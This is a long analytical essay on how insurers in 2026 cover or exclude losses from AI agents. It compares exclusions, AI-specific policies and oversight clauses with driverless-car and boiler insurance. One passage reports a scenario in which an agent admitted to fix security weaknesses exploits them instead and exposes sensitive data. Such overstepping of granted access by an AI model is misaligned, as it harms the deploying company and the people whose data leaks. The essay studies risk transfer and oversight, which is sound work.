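Without waiting for circuit breakers or better models of shared failures, many American insurers filed contract wording during 2026 that lets them refuse AI claims, while a smaller group sold policies that explicitly cover AI losses. Most cover for AI agents probably still comes from older policies that don't mention AI. An outsider can infer different things from each kind of policy. Little public wording deals with whether a person has to approve what an agent does.

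### Exclusions for generative AI

The best-known exclusions come from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts standard wording that American insurers can adopt. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the agents' association Big "I", describes three optional generative AI exclusions that Verisk has offered for liability policies since January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 applies only to personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

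The clauses define generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses, including text and code. The invoice agent fits this definition. Trout and colleagues object that the definition puts systems that produce content and wait for further input in the same category as agents that plan and act over long periods.

The words "arising out of" in an AI exclusion can remove a lot of cover. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* says a builder who uses AI for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that project. The insurance broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the clause may apply even if only a consultant or supplier used the AI. As of July 2026, no leading court case had shown how judges will read these exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in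 AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

These clauses matter less for the invoice agent than the publicity suggests, because general liability insurance probably wouldn't have covered a misdirected payment even without them.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has a much broader exclusion for directors' liability, professional liability and fiduciary policies. It bars coverage for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by the policyholder or anyone else.

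Suppose a bookkeeping firm runs the invoice agent for its clients, and the agent sends $50,000 of a client's money to a forger. The client sues, and the firm claims on its professional liability policy. If the policy has Berkley's exclusion, the firm has no cover even if a clerk approved the payment, so it can't regain cover by supervising the agent. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion also applies when a policyholder fails to recognise AI content from a third party. The firm might therefore have no cover even if it used no AI itself, because the forger may have used AI to make the invoice.

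Other insurers, including AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia, have filed their own exclusions, according to Leung and colleagues. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes a clause that is narrower than Berkley's in one respect. It excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI, but only if the policyholder used it.

### How many policies contain an exclusion?

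Nobody seems to know what insurers cover and exclude today. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched state filings up to July 31, 2026, and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Rosanes reports that there had been none a year earlier.

Each record is a filing in one state, so an insurer that files the same form in every state creates about 50 records. The 4,078 records could come from about 80 such insurers, or from many more that each operate in a few states. The records also don't show how many customers have an exclusion in their policy. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, whose company offers underwriters evidence about AI risk: "Just because it's filed doesn't mean that it's been implemented". Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's clauses, told Insurance Journal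 in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved over 80 percent of such forms, so regulators aren't the main obstacle. Competition may be a bigger one. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects insurers to adopt some version of the exclusions quickly, but she thinks some will hesitate because customers now use AI throughout their businesses and may prefer a policy without the exclusion.

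In October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, objected to broad AI exclusions because they could create "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer said that AI is often one part of a familiar kind of loss and impossible to separate from the other causes (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns its money by arranging insurance, so it benefits when insurers offer more coverage. Studer's argument still seems right, since a payment to a forger can have several causes.

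Doyle also said there had been "very limited claim activity to date". If so, insurers are excluding AI because they fear future losses or can't price them, not because agents have already caused many claims. Few claims wouldn't mean that losses are rare, since many losses never become claims. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a 2026 Gallagher survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their policyholders had already had losses linked to AI. The share of policyholders with such losses could be much lower, because a professional may have hundreds of clients and need only one case to answer yes.

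### Does cyber insurance cover an agent that nobody hacked?

Most cyber policies are designed for security events, but an agent can cause the same damage without one. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The company's loss involves no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start.

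In August 2026, the insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies with such cases in mind. Cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing definitions apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE's position is that the cyber policy still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said it was developing new cover.

Some insurers were also discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single AI model causes losses at many companies. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may classify as a non-cyber event.

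This second exclusion matters more for unsupervised operation, since an invoice agent that pays a forger is using permissions the company gave it.

Cyber underwriters may also be examining the wrong safeguards. Hinton reports that Kenneally classified 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. She found that standard cyber controls, such as software patching or a second login step, would not have helped in 329 of them and would have helped only partly in the other 28. Kenneally has an interest in this result because her company offers an alternative, but her reasoning applies well to the invoice agent. Patching and secure logins can't establish that an authorised payment is correct, so a company could answer a cyber insurer's usual questions perfectly while its agent paid one in five forged invoices.

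### How good is the evidence on silent cover?

Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from policies that don't mention AI, but they give no calculation, which makes it hard to check. They also quote a source who thinks many insurers "don't know how exposed they are to AI risks" because they haven't asked and have no data. If that's right, nobody can have measured how much of the exposure comes from these policies. The figure is better read as an informed guess that the share is very large.

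Other sources support that guess but don't give a number. A think-tank report in September 2026 warned brokers not to assume that policies cover AI, because most insurers are silent about it (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). The insurer Chubb tells buyers in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* that policies "vary considerably" in how they treat AI losses. It advises them to check, for example, whether an AI system's output counts as an "instruction" under a crime policy. That definition could determine whether the insurer pays a claim after a company's agent receives a forged payment request.

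Professional liability may be changing fastest. Rosanes reports research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 insurers in this market moved from policies that didn't mention AI to policies that either set express terms for it or excluded it absolutely. Trades Coverage found no state-approved standalone product that would restore the cover that the ISO clauses take away from contractors.

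### Policies that name AI losses

Several of the new products come from managing general agents, companies that design and sell policies on behalf of the insurers who carry the risk. The table draws mainly on Leung and colleagues' catalogue of products. A dash means that the catalogue has no figure.

| Product | What triggers payment | Highest limit | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | An AI system performs worse than its seller guaranteed | – | Munich Re, with others through Mosaic |
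| HSB AI Liability | AI causes injury, property damage or advertising injury | – | HSB, part of Munich Re |
| Armilla | Liability for AI errors, such as false output | $25 million | Chaucer and Axis Capital |
| AIUC | Liability for AI failures, including those of agents | $50 million | Insurers behind AIUC |
| Testudo | Claims by other people over AI outputs | – | Lloyd's-backed insurers |
| Harbor (planned) | Losses its monitoring doesn't prevent | – | Harbor itself |

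Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. The seller of an AI system guarantees a level of performance to its customers, and Munich Re covers what the seller owes if the system falls short. Because the payment depends on measured performance, the guarantee can be good evidence of accuracy. But it may not measure what matters most to a company that processes invoices, such as whether the agent pays forgers. An agent guaranteed to read 99 percent of invoices correctly could misread 100 out of 10,000 and pay several forgers while still meeting the target.

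HSB launched its product for small businesses in March 2026. It covers roughly the harms that CG 40 47 excludes, and other insurers can add it to their own policies once a state approves it. Like general liability insurance, it doesn't clearly cover a payment sent to the wrong account.

Testudo began underwriting in January 2026. Before the launch, Big "I" listed five kinds of claim Testudo's policy would cover: financial loss to a third party from AI errors, intellectual property infringement and defamation, bodily injury, property damage, and unauthorised disclosure of data. The bookkeeping firm might be covered if its client sued, provided a payment counts as an AI "output". A company that lost its own money to a forger would have no claim under these headings, because nobody else suffered the loss.

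Testudo also promised not to require "invasive, time-consuming audits". That appeals to buyers, but it means outsiders can't assume from the policy that anyone tested the agent.

Harbor wants to monitor every agent that a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and back the remaining risk with its own money. Bearing those losses would give it a strong reason to monitor well. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reported in October that Harbor had just raised $10 million. But that would pay for only 200 invoice losses of $50,000, even if Harbor spent nothing on staff or software.

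Insurers have also added AI clauses to ordinary cyber policies. According to a blog post on tianpan.co (2026), Coalition put one in its base policy after offering it as an option for a year, Cowbell announced a product with AI cover in April 2026, and some of these add-ons explicitly cover what agents do. It isn't always clear which products are on sale. Rosanes wrote in July that the insurer CFC had already added AI wording to several policies, but in August CFC's own page, *What does autonomous AI change for insurance?* (Carmichael, 2026), offered to explain how the company "will be providing" such cover.

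The public limits of $25 million and $50 million are the most these insurers offer, and a customer may have bought much less. Either limit would be ample for an invoice agent with a bank cap of $500,000 a day, as long as the policy covers the loss. Trout and colleagues think the largest companies will need limits ten to a hundred times higher, and they describe current products as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

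### What does AIUC-1 certification test?

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties its policy to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often require companies to take certain steps to get certified. AIUC-1 is probably the closest thing on the market to insurance that certifies an agent.

AIUC-1 covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents that companies deploy, and AIUC revises it every quarter. Trout and colleagues compare it with three other AI standards. Only AIUC-1 requires an agent to reach set scores in standard tests, which outside evaluators run every quarter. The others recommend or require testing but set no pass mark. Trout and colleagues liken the difference to measuring a car's braking distance instead of asking whether it has brakes. For false output, AIUC-1 prescribes safeguards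 such as visible citations and a filter that checks answers against source material.

The audit for the certificate gives an insurer test results and records that speed up underwriting. If the company later falls out of compliance, the insurer may also have grounds to refuse a claim, as already happens with security certificates in cyber insurance. This gives the company a reason to maintain its safeguards, but it also means a client can't be sure a certified company's policy will pay.

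AIUC writes the standard, sells the insurance and employs the lead author of the comparison, which discloses the conflict of interest. Outside evaluators reduce this conflict. Managing general agents such as AIUC usually earn commission on premiums, so if AIUC certifies an AI agent too generously, the insurers behind AIUC may bear most of the loss.

The tests also leave gaps that matter for an agent working alone. If the model is updated the day after a quarterly test, the results could be out of date for three months unless somebody retests the agent. AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so the certificate is weak evidence about failures that many agents share. Trout and colleagues point out that a certified agent that trades for a broker is far riskier than a certified one that summarises documents for a law firm. In this comparison, they don't give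 a test score at which a company could stop approving an agent's actions.

*Coverage · Agentic AI*, a page on the agent-insurance marketing site agentinsured.eu, describes a February 2026 policy for the AI voice company ElevenLabs as the closest precedent for covering agents' outputs, including faulty use of tools. AIUC-1 supported that policy. Although the site has reason to be optimistic, it describes cover for autonomous execution as still in development.

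### What do insurers require or ask about human oversight?

The clearest wording about supervision comes from insurance for architects and engineers. Some of their professional liability policies now exclude AI-assisted work. According to a press release, WBOC's *AI-Assisted Design Work and E&O*, firms most often negotiate a clause that restores cover for AI tools "used under human oversight" but still excludes unsupervised or autonomous use. Firms that can document their checks and have a licensed professional sign off on the work often get better terms. A press release is weak evidence of how common the clause is, but it does show that cover can depend on human supervision.

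Under a clause like this, a firm can benefit from an approval step that catches few errors. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent would cause losses of $100,000 a year without review, and its clerk catches 13.6 percent of them, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment. The expected loss falls only to $86,400, but all of it is now insured. If the premium stayed the same, the firm would save money by paying a clerk $40,000 a year even if the clerk caught nothing, because without the clerk it would bear $100,000 a year in uninsured losses. An insurer could avoid this by covering the firm only if its clerk catches enough forged test invoices.

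Underwriters may find it easier to insure a person's mistake than an AI agent's. According to a report summarised by Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan on a blog of the law firm Slaughter and May, an underwriter may be willing to cover a person's failure to notice an error in a language model's output. That failure resembles ordinary professional negligence, which insurers have long priced. A loss from output that nobody checked doesn't fit that pattern.

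Insurers are also starting to ask about oversight, which Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* calls "the essential guardrail". A source in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* was beginning to see insurers look for a human in the loop, but he couldn't confirm that a company's AI governance was a standard or decisive factor in underwriting. In Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, says insurers are watching which permissions agents have and what safeguards apply before an agent acts.

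Actual application forms can be much cruder. Philadelphia Indemnity asks what share of revenue comes from AI software or services and whether the business uses generative AI to produce original content, according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*. Its form doesn't usefully define AI. On another form, *AI Software*, companies that sell such software report whether they build their own models, rely on other companies' models, collect data from the web, and let customers deploy agents. None of these questions would reveal whether a person approves an agent's actions.

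Trout and colleagues suggest better questions. An underwriter should ask whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it has, and how it hands difficult cases to a person. Ideally the company would also report how often people override the agent. A low override rate can be hard to interpret, because a clerk who has rejected none of the last 10,000 payments may have an excellent agent or may not be reading the invoices.

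No publicly known policy expressly covers an agent acting without human approval, and no insurer is known to publish different prices with and without approval. Most contracts and premiums are private, so such policies and price differences may exist. A policy that covers an agent's actions and doesn't mention approval would probably cover unapproved actions too. But if a firm told its insurer that a clerk approves every payment and then dismissed the clerk, the insurer might dispute a later claim.

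For the bookkeeping firm whose agent sent a client's $50,000 to a forger, the main kinds of wording would probably work out as follows:

| Policy | A clerk approved the payment | Nobody approved it |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Not covered | Not covered |
| Professional liability with Berkley's exclusion | Not covered | Not covered |
| Professional liability with a clause for supervised AI | Covered | Not covered |
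| Testudo | Covered, if a payment is an AI output | The same |
| Cyber, with no break-in | Uncertain | Uncertain, perhaps a non-cyber event |

Only the clause for supervised AI clearly treats the two cases differently, and it favours keeping the clerk.

### What can a client infer from a firm's policy?

The bookkeeping firm might tell a client that its AI agent is insured. If the firm means an ordinary cyber or professional liability policy, the client learns only that the firm buys insurance and perhaps that it has decent passwords and backups.

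A policy that names AI agents is somewhat better evidence than one that doesn't, even if the insurer never tested the particular agent. The insurer has decided to accept losses from AI agents, though perhaps at a high price, and the client has a better chance of compensation.

Among these products, a policy tied to a current AIUC-1 certificate provides the strongest evidence, because outside evaluators have tested the agent against a pass mark. But most of that evidence comes from the tests, and the client could ask to see the results even if the firm had no insurance. Neither the tests nor the policy shows that the agent would be as safe without the clerk.

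The client could learn more by asking for the coverage limit the firm bought, the exclusions, and the firm's answers on the application form, especially those about human approval. If the firm told the insurer that a clerk checks every payment, the insurer agreed to cover a supervised agent, so the policy is no evidence that anyone has judged the agent safe to work alone.

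## What does the insurance of driverless cars show?

Much more is known about how driverless taxis perform without human supervision than about how AI agents do. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities. Remote staff can advise a car in ambiguous situations, but nobody approves its manoeuvres or sits ready to prevent a crash. Insurers have therefore had several years to respond to software that took over a dangerous job from people.

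### Eleven claims in 25.3 million miles

The best insurance evidence comes from *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024). Di Lillo and colleagues, who work for Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, counted the liability claims that other people made against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. They found nine for property damage and two for injuries.

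For comparison, they used Swiss Re's data on privately owned cars to estimate how many such claims human drivers cause per mile, adjusted for the zip codes where Waymo drove. Jang reports that Waymo's rate was 88 percent lower for property damage and 92 percent lower for injuries. Human drivers would therefore have caused about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Compared with recent car models with driver assistance, Waymo's rates were 86 and 90 percent lower.

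Chance can't plausibly explain such a wide gap, even with only eleven claims. If the human rates are right, the 95 percent interval for the reduction is about 77 to 95 percent for property damage and 71 to 99 percent for injuries. The comparison may slightly understate Waymo's advantage, because the human rates include motorway miles, where crashes are rarer, and Waymo's cars stayed off motorways at the time. But Waymo supplied its own claims record, and people can bring injury claims years after a crash.

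Nobody seems to have published a larger study of claims since. Jang still relied on this one in June 2026, four months after Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles. Waymo's newer figures, such as those in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), cover crashes instead of claims.

### A check by the insurers' own researchers

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 federal records of crashes involving driverless technology from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and anything that wasn't a crash on a public road with the automation engaged, which left 736 crashes. Because the figures for human drivers include only crashes reported to the police, the researchers read each description and judged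 that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of the 736.

Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles:

| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
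| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Austin's figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. The overall reduction is solid, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent, but the researchers had to rely on mileage that Waymo itself published.

The reduction is smaller than in the claims study partly because the count includes crashes that other drivers caused. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40 percent less often. A liability insurer mostly pays for crashes its customer causes, so its claims should fall by a larger percentage than crashes overall.

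Waymo's cars were also in 81 percent fewer injury crashes, partly because almost half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt.

The study can't show whether Waymo prevents deaths. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, but at the human rate they would have had only about 1.1 on average, with a 33 percent chance of none. Waymo would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the 95 percent upper bound on its fatal crash rate down to the human rate. It has now driven farther than that, so its later record should be more informative.

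In *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026), the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) says insurers still need credible data on how often losses happen, how large they are, what causes them and what repairs cost before they can price automated miles differently. This objection is reasonable, because expensive sensors may keep the cost of insuring a car from falling as much as its crash rate.

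### Nobody has compared the same car with and without a supervisor

The company with the invoice agent wants to know how much worse the agent would do without its clerk. The equivalent comparison for cars is between a Waymo with nobody at the wheel and the same Waymo with a trained person ready to take over. The IIHS researchers found 25 police-reportable Waymo crashes outside driverless operation. But Waymo publishes mileage only for its driverless cars, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for the supervised ones.

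Both the claims study and the IIHS study compare software driving alone with people driving alone. For other road users that is probably the right comparison, because without Waymo a person would be driving the taxi. The studies are good evidence for replacing human drivers with this software in these cities. But they don't show how many of the remaining crashes a supervisor would have prevented, so they can't support the claim that removing a supervisor makes a machine cheaper to insure.

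IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the monotony of supervising partial automation can make people less attentive and that many drivers trust these systems too much. Anthropic's testers seem to have had the same problem when they approved dangerous commands late in long sessions.

### Half price for miles that software drives

In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced a price cut of about 50 percent per mile when Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software is driving, according to Claims Journal (2026). The FSD that Tesla sells to car owners requires a driver to watch the road and be ready to take over, and InsideEVs objects to Lemonade's name for the product, "Autonomous Car" insurance, for this reason. Lemonade is therefore charging less for a person supervising the software than for a person driving without it, and the discount does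 not cover unsupervised software.

The discount also doesn't seem to be based on Lemonade's own claims data. Lemonade tells customers that it is "based on Tesla's safety data", which it says show that FSD miles are twice as safe as manual ones, and cites no claims record. Earlier claims data gave little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, according to research that IIHS reported in 2024. The data came from insurers of 85 percent of private cars in the United States, but those insurers couldn't see whether the system was on at the time of a crash, so the data would understate any benefit.

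Lemonade knows which miles the software drove and which version was installed, because the cars report both. It could therefore build a much better claims record than the earlier researchers had, but it would still need to allow for where people use FSD. Suppose owners use FSD on motorways and drive themselves in cities, and motorway miles cause half as many claims as city miles no matter who drives. FSD miles would then look twice as safe even if the software prevented no crashes. A 50 percent discount would be fair for those miles, since an insurer only has to predict its claims, but it would give no good reason to trust the software in a city.

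Competition probably explains part of the discount. Tesla also sells insurance and should know at least as much about FSD as Lemonade does, yet Electrek puts Tesla's FSD discount at no more than 10 percent. The gap is smaller than it looks, because Lemonade's discount doesn't apply to the fixed part of its price. For example, if Lemonade charged $30 a month plus 6 cents a mile, and halved the per-mile rate for FSD, someone who drove 1,000 miles a month, half of them with FSD, would pay $75 instead of $90, or 17 percent less. Lemonade has also promised further cuts as FSD improves, a promise it made before it had claims from the new versions.

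### British insurers wrote a list of criteria

British insurers tried to define directly when a driver could stop watching the road. In November 2017 the Association of British Insurers (ABI) published ten criteria for calling a car automated. It planned to have Thatcham Research, a vehicle safety and repair research body, assess any car marketed as "automated" or "driverless" against them (Moran, 2017, *Insurers set out tests to define when a driverless car is truly*). The criteria included where the system may operate, how it hands control back to the driver, whether it can stop safely if the driver doesn't respond, and what data it records in a crash.

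Insurers had a financial reason to care because a bill before Parliament would make them liable when an automated system caused a crash, as Auto Express reported. The bill didn't define such systems clearly. Thatcham Research also wanted immediate access to data after a crash, so that insurers could tell whether the driver or the system was at fault. The ABI thought drivers should stay alert and do nothing else until cars were fully automated, according to Out-Law News' *Motorists must wait until full automation before carrying out other activities*. Thatcham and the ABI later issued 12 further guidelines. Thatcham then expected that drivers might legally be able to text or watch a film during limited automated driving sometime after 2021.

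These insurers asked for features that engineers can inspect, much as an insurer might ask whether the invoice agent can pay only approved accounts. They didn't suggest that a low premium would show when a driver could stop watching.

Parliament kept the insurers' duty to pay but let the government decide which cars can safely drive themselves. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The transport secretary keeps a list of the cars that qualify. Wheels Within Wales quotes Thatcham's research director welcoming the list because insurers need it to classify vehicles.

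The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a fuller system, following a joint review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission that covered both initial authorisation and safety in use. The government authorises vehicles under safety principles that must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than the benchmark in the Waymo studies, which includes drivers who were drunk or looking at their phones. Separately, the company responsible for the vehicle must be in good financial standing. The ABI's criteria contributed to the debate but did not become the legal test.

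### California asks for money and a safety case

California also treats the ability to pay as separate from safety. A company needs a permit to put driverless cars on public roads, and has to show that it could pay damages. The California Code of Regulations set the amount at $5 million for testing and allowed insurance, a surety bond (a third party's promise to pay if the company doesn't) or self-insurance. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a draft of the rules for commercial service, allows the same three forms.

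A company that insures itself can therefore meet the requirement without any insurer examining its cars. Meeting it is also weak evidence about a large fleet, because $5 million is $1,250 per car for an operator with 4,000 cars and $250 per car for one with 20,000. Waymo plans roughly that growth by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026).

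The safety review is much more demanding. Under the rules adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). For cars, each test phase requires 50,000 miles. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Inside Global Tech confirms that companies need both the safety case and proof that they can pay.

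The test miles alone would prove very little. At the human rate in the IIHS study, an average driver would have about 0.2 police-reported crashes in 50,000 miles, and so an 82 percent chance of having none. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case.

The regulator can also withdraw its permission. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a Waymo competitor, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and Cruise later abandoned its robotaxi programme. The 2026 rules also allow less drastic responses, such as limiting the size of a fleet, its speed, or where and in what weather it may drive.

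Insurers may get a bigger role in Europe. Allianz Partners will help Waymo develop fleet and liability cover, claims handling and safety research, starting in Germany (Browning, 2026, *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*). An insurer that does safety research with its customer could learn far more than one that only reads an application form. But German authorities still have to approve the vehicle and the area where it operates.

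### How similar are driverless cars and AI agents?

| | Driverless taxi | Invoice agent | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | Mile | Payment | No obvious unit |
| Human benchmark | Claims against millions of drivers | Clerks' errors, which few companies record | Different for every task |
| Loss from one event | Limited physically, less so in court | Limited if the bank enforces a cap | Hard to limit |
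| Operating area | Permitted streets and conditions | Approved accounts | Whatever its login can reach |
| Compulsory reporting | Crashes, and in California also mileage | No general duty | No general duty |
| Shared software | One company runs the whole fleet | Many companies rent the same model | Many companies rent the same model |

Payments are a fairly good unit of exposure for the invoice agent, because a payment means the same thing whether a clerk or an agent makes it. The same is true of a mile driven by a person or by software, and PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that insurers price robotaxis by the mile.

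The lack of a human benchmark is a bigger problem. Car insurers have studied for decades how drivers' past behaviour predicts their accidents, and NAMIC's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology and the Insurance Impact* (2025) describes this as a foundation of their rates. Nobody has a comparable record of how often clerks pay forged invoices. A company could start one cheaply by logging its clerks' errors for a year or two before it hands the work to an agent, since it can't collect this data once the clerks are gone.

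A driverless car can hurt only the people near it, but this does not tightly limit losses, because American juries can award very large sums. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports an underwriter's warning that fewer injuries may not reduce robotaxi liability losses. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over one fatal crash involving its older Autopilot system, almost fifty times the $5 million that California requires. The invoice agent may be easier to insure in this respect, because a bank can enforce a dollar cap.

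Incident reports are of limited use without figures on how much a system is used. The IIHS researchers found 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars but couldn't calculate a crash rate, because Cruise didn't publish the mileage they needed.

A bad software update could affect every Waymo at once, much as it could affect every AI agent that shares software. But Waymo runs the whole fleet, so it would usually notice a problem quickly and could suspend service. In May 2026 it suspended service in Atlanta because floods confused its cars, according to a headline that accompanies *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (Jergler 2026). If 20,000 cars each drive 150 miles a day, the IIHS rate implies about four police-reportable crashes a day. An update that tripled this to twelve would be hard to miss, and Waymo could take every car off the road within hours.

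Only the model's provider could stop all the invoice agents at once, and it usually doesn't see the losses. Waymo is also responsible for crashes its software causes, so it has more reason to act than an AI supplier whose contracts leave most losses with the customer.

Claims data can still show whether a narrow agent causes fewer losses than the people it replaced, as they did for Waymo. That would require a stable unit, a human benchmark and honest reporting of both losses and use. Collecting the data would also take time. Waymo had carried passengers without a driver for several years before the 25.3-million-mile study appeared, so the study could confirm the decision to remove supervision but couldn't have been the basis for it. To make that first decision, a company with an invoice agent could borrow more from California's permit process. It could test the agent under the clerk's supervision,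 then let it make small payments alone, and record the evidence for each step so that someone who doesn't profit from the answer can check it.

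## Did insurers' judgements make earlier technologies safer?

Driverless taxis have carried the public for only a few years, but insurers have judged dangerous technologies for much longer. They were covering steam boilers by 1859, electrical hazards by the 1890s, nuclear power stations from 1957 and data breaches from the early 2000s. The same questions apply to each:

| | Steam boilers | Electrical goods | Nuclear power | Cyber risk |
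|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did insurers check? | Individual boilers, usually every year | Product designs, in a laboratory | Individual plants | Mostly answers to questionnaires |
| What could they lose? | Often about $5,000 a boiler | Fire claims, though the laboratory itself paid none | A fixed sum per accident | A limited sum, with many catastrophes excluded |
| Who relied on their approval? | State inspectors | Buyers and regulators | Not the regulator, which licenses plants itself | The US government hoped to |
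| What happened to losses? | Deaths fell in Britain after 1870 | No clear measure | Serious incidents fell more than tenfold | Insurers usually made money, but the effect on attacks is unknown |

### British boilers that insurers couldn't shut down

In the early nineteenth century engineers began to run boilers at much higher pressures, and many of the people in charge of them didn't understand the danger. Some put bricks on the safety valve to get more pressure. Recorded explosions in Britain killed 209 people in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*.

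In 1855 steam users in Manchester formed an association that inspected members' boilers for 30 shillings a year each. It refused to sell insurance because its committee thought insurance would make owners careless. But some owners wanted the inspector to have money at stake, and in 1859 a rival company began selling inspection and insurance together. By 1864 the association had lost so much business that it agreed to pay if a boiler it had inspected exploded.

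Insurers didn't always inspect the boilers they covered, even though they had money at stake. Owners often insured a boiler for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, because it was a cheap way to get it inspected. The insurer then had so little to lose that it sometimes skipped the inspection.

Bartrip reports that privately inspected boilers had good safety records. This is weak evidence that the inspections prevented explosions, because the firms that paid for them may have taken better care of their boilers anyway. Parliament heard this suggestion in 1870, and also heard that fewer than 20,000 boilers, out of at least 100,000, were under private inspection.

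An insurer also couldn't shut down a dangerous boiler, only refuse to renew the policy. The chairman of one insurer knew of owners who had kept using boilers his company had rejected, sometimes with disastrous results. Many owners also didn't want to stop production for an internal examination, so the insurer had to drop the customer or inspect only the outside.

Allen argues that for many American businesses today, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That wasn't true of British boilers. It will be true of AI agents only if a customer, a lender or the law requires insurance.

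Deaths from boiler explosions fell from about 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 a year between 1881 and 1885, although boiler use grew dramatically. Private inspection may have helped. But boilermakers also switched from wrought iron to mild steel and improved their riveting, and an 1880 law made it easier for injured workers to claim against employers. Bartrip can't say how much each contributed.

### What American states accept from boiler insurers

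The American insurer HSB, which now also sells AI liability cover, began in 1866 as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its founders thought of insurance mainly as a way to get boilers inspected. Insurance would give owners a reason to allow an inspection, and the insurer's risk of losing money would guarantee that the inspection was good.

Boiler insurers spent about half of all premium income on inspection, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for actuaries from about 1916. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects, of which 22,077 were dangerous.

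Suppose an insurer spent half of the invoice agent's $130,000 premium on testing the agent. That would pay for a thorough examination but leave only $65,000 to cover expected losses of $100,000. The insurer would break even, before its other costs, only if the testing prevented more than a third of those losses. A boiler insurer could afford to spend half the premium on inspections because inspectors could find a corroded plate before it burst. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors can prevent as large a share of an agent's losses.

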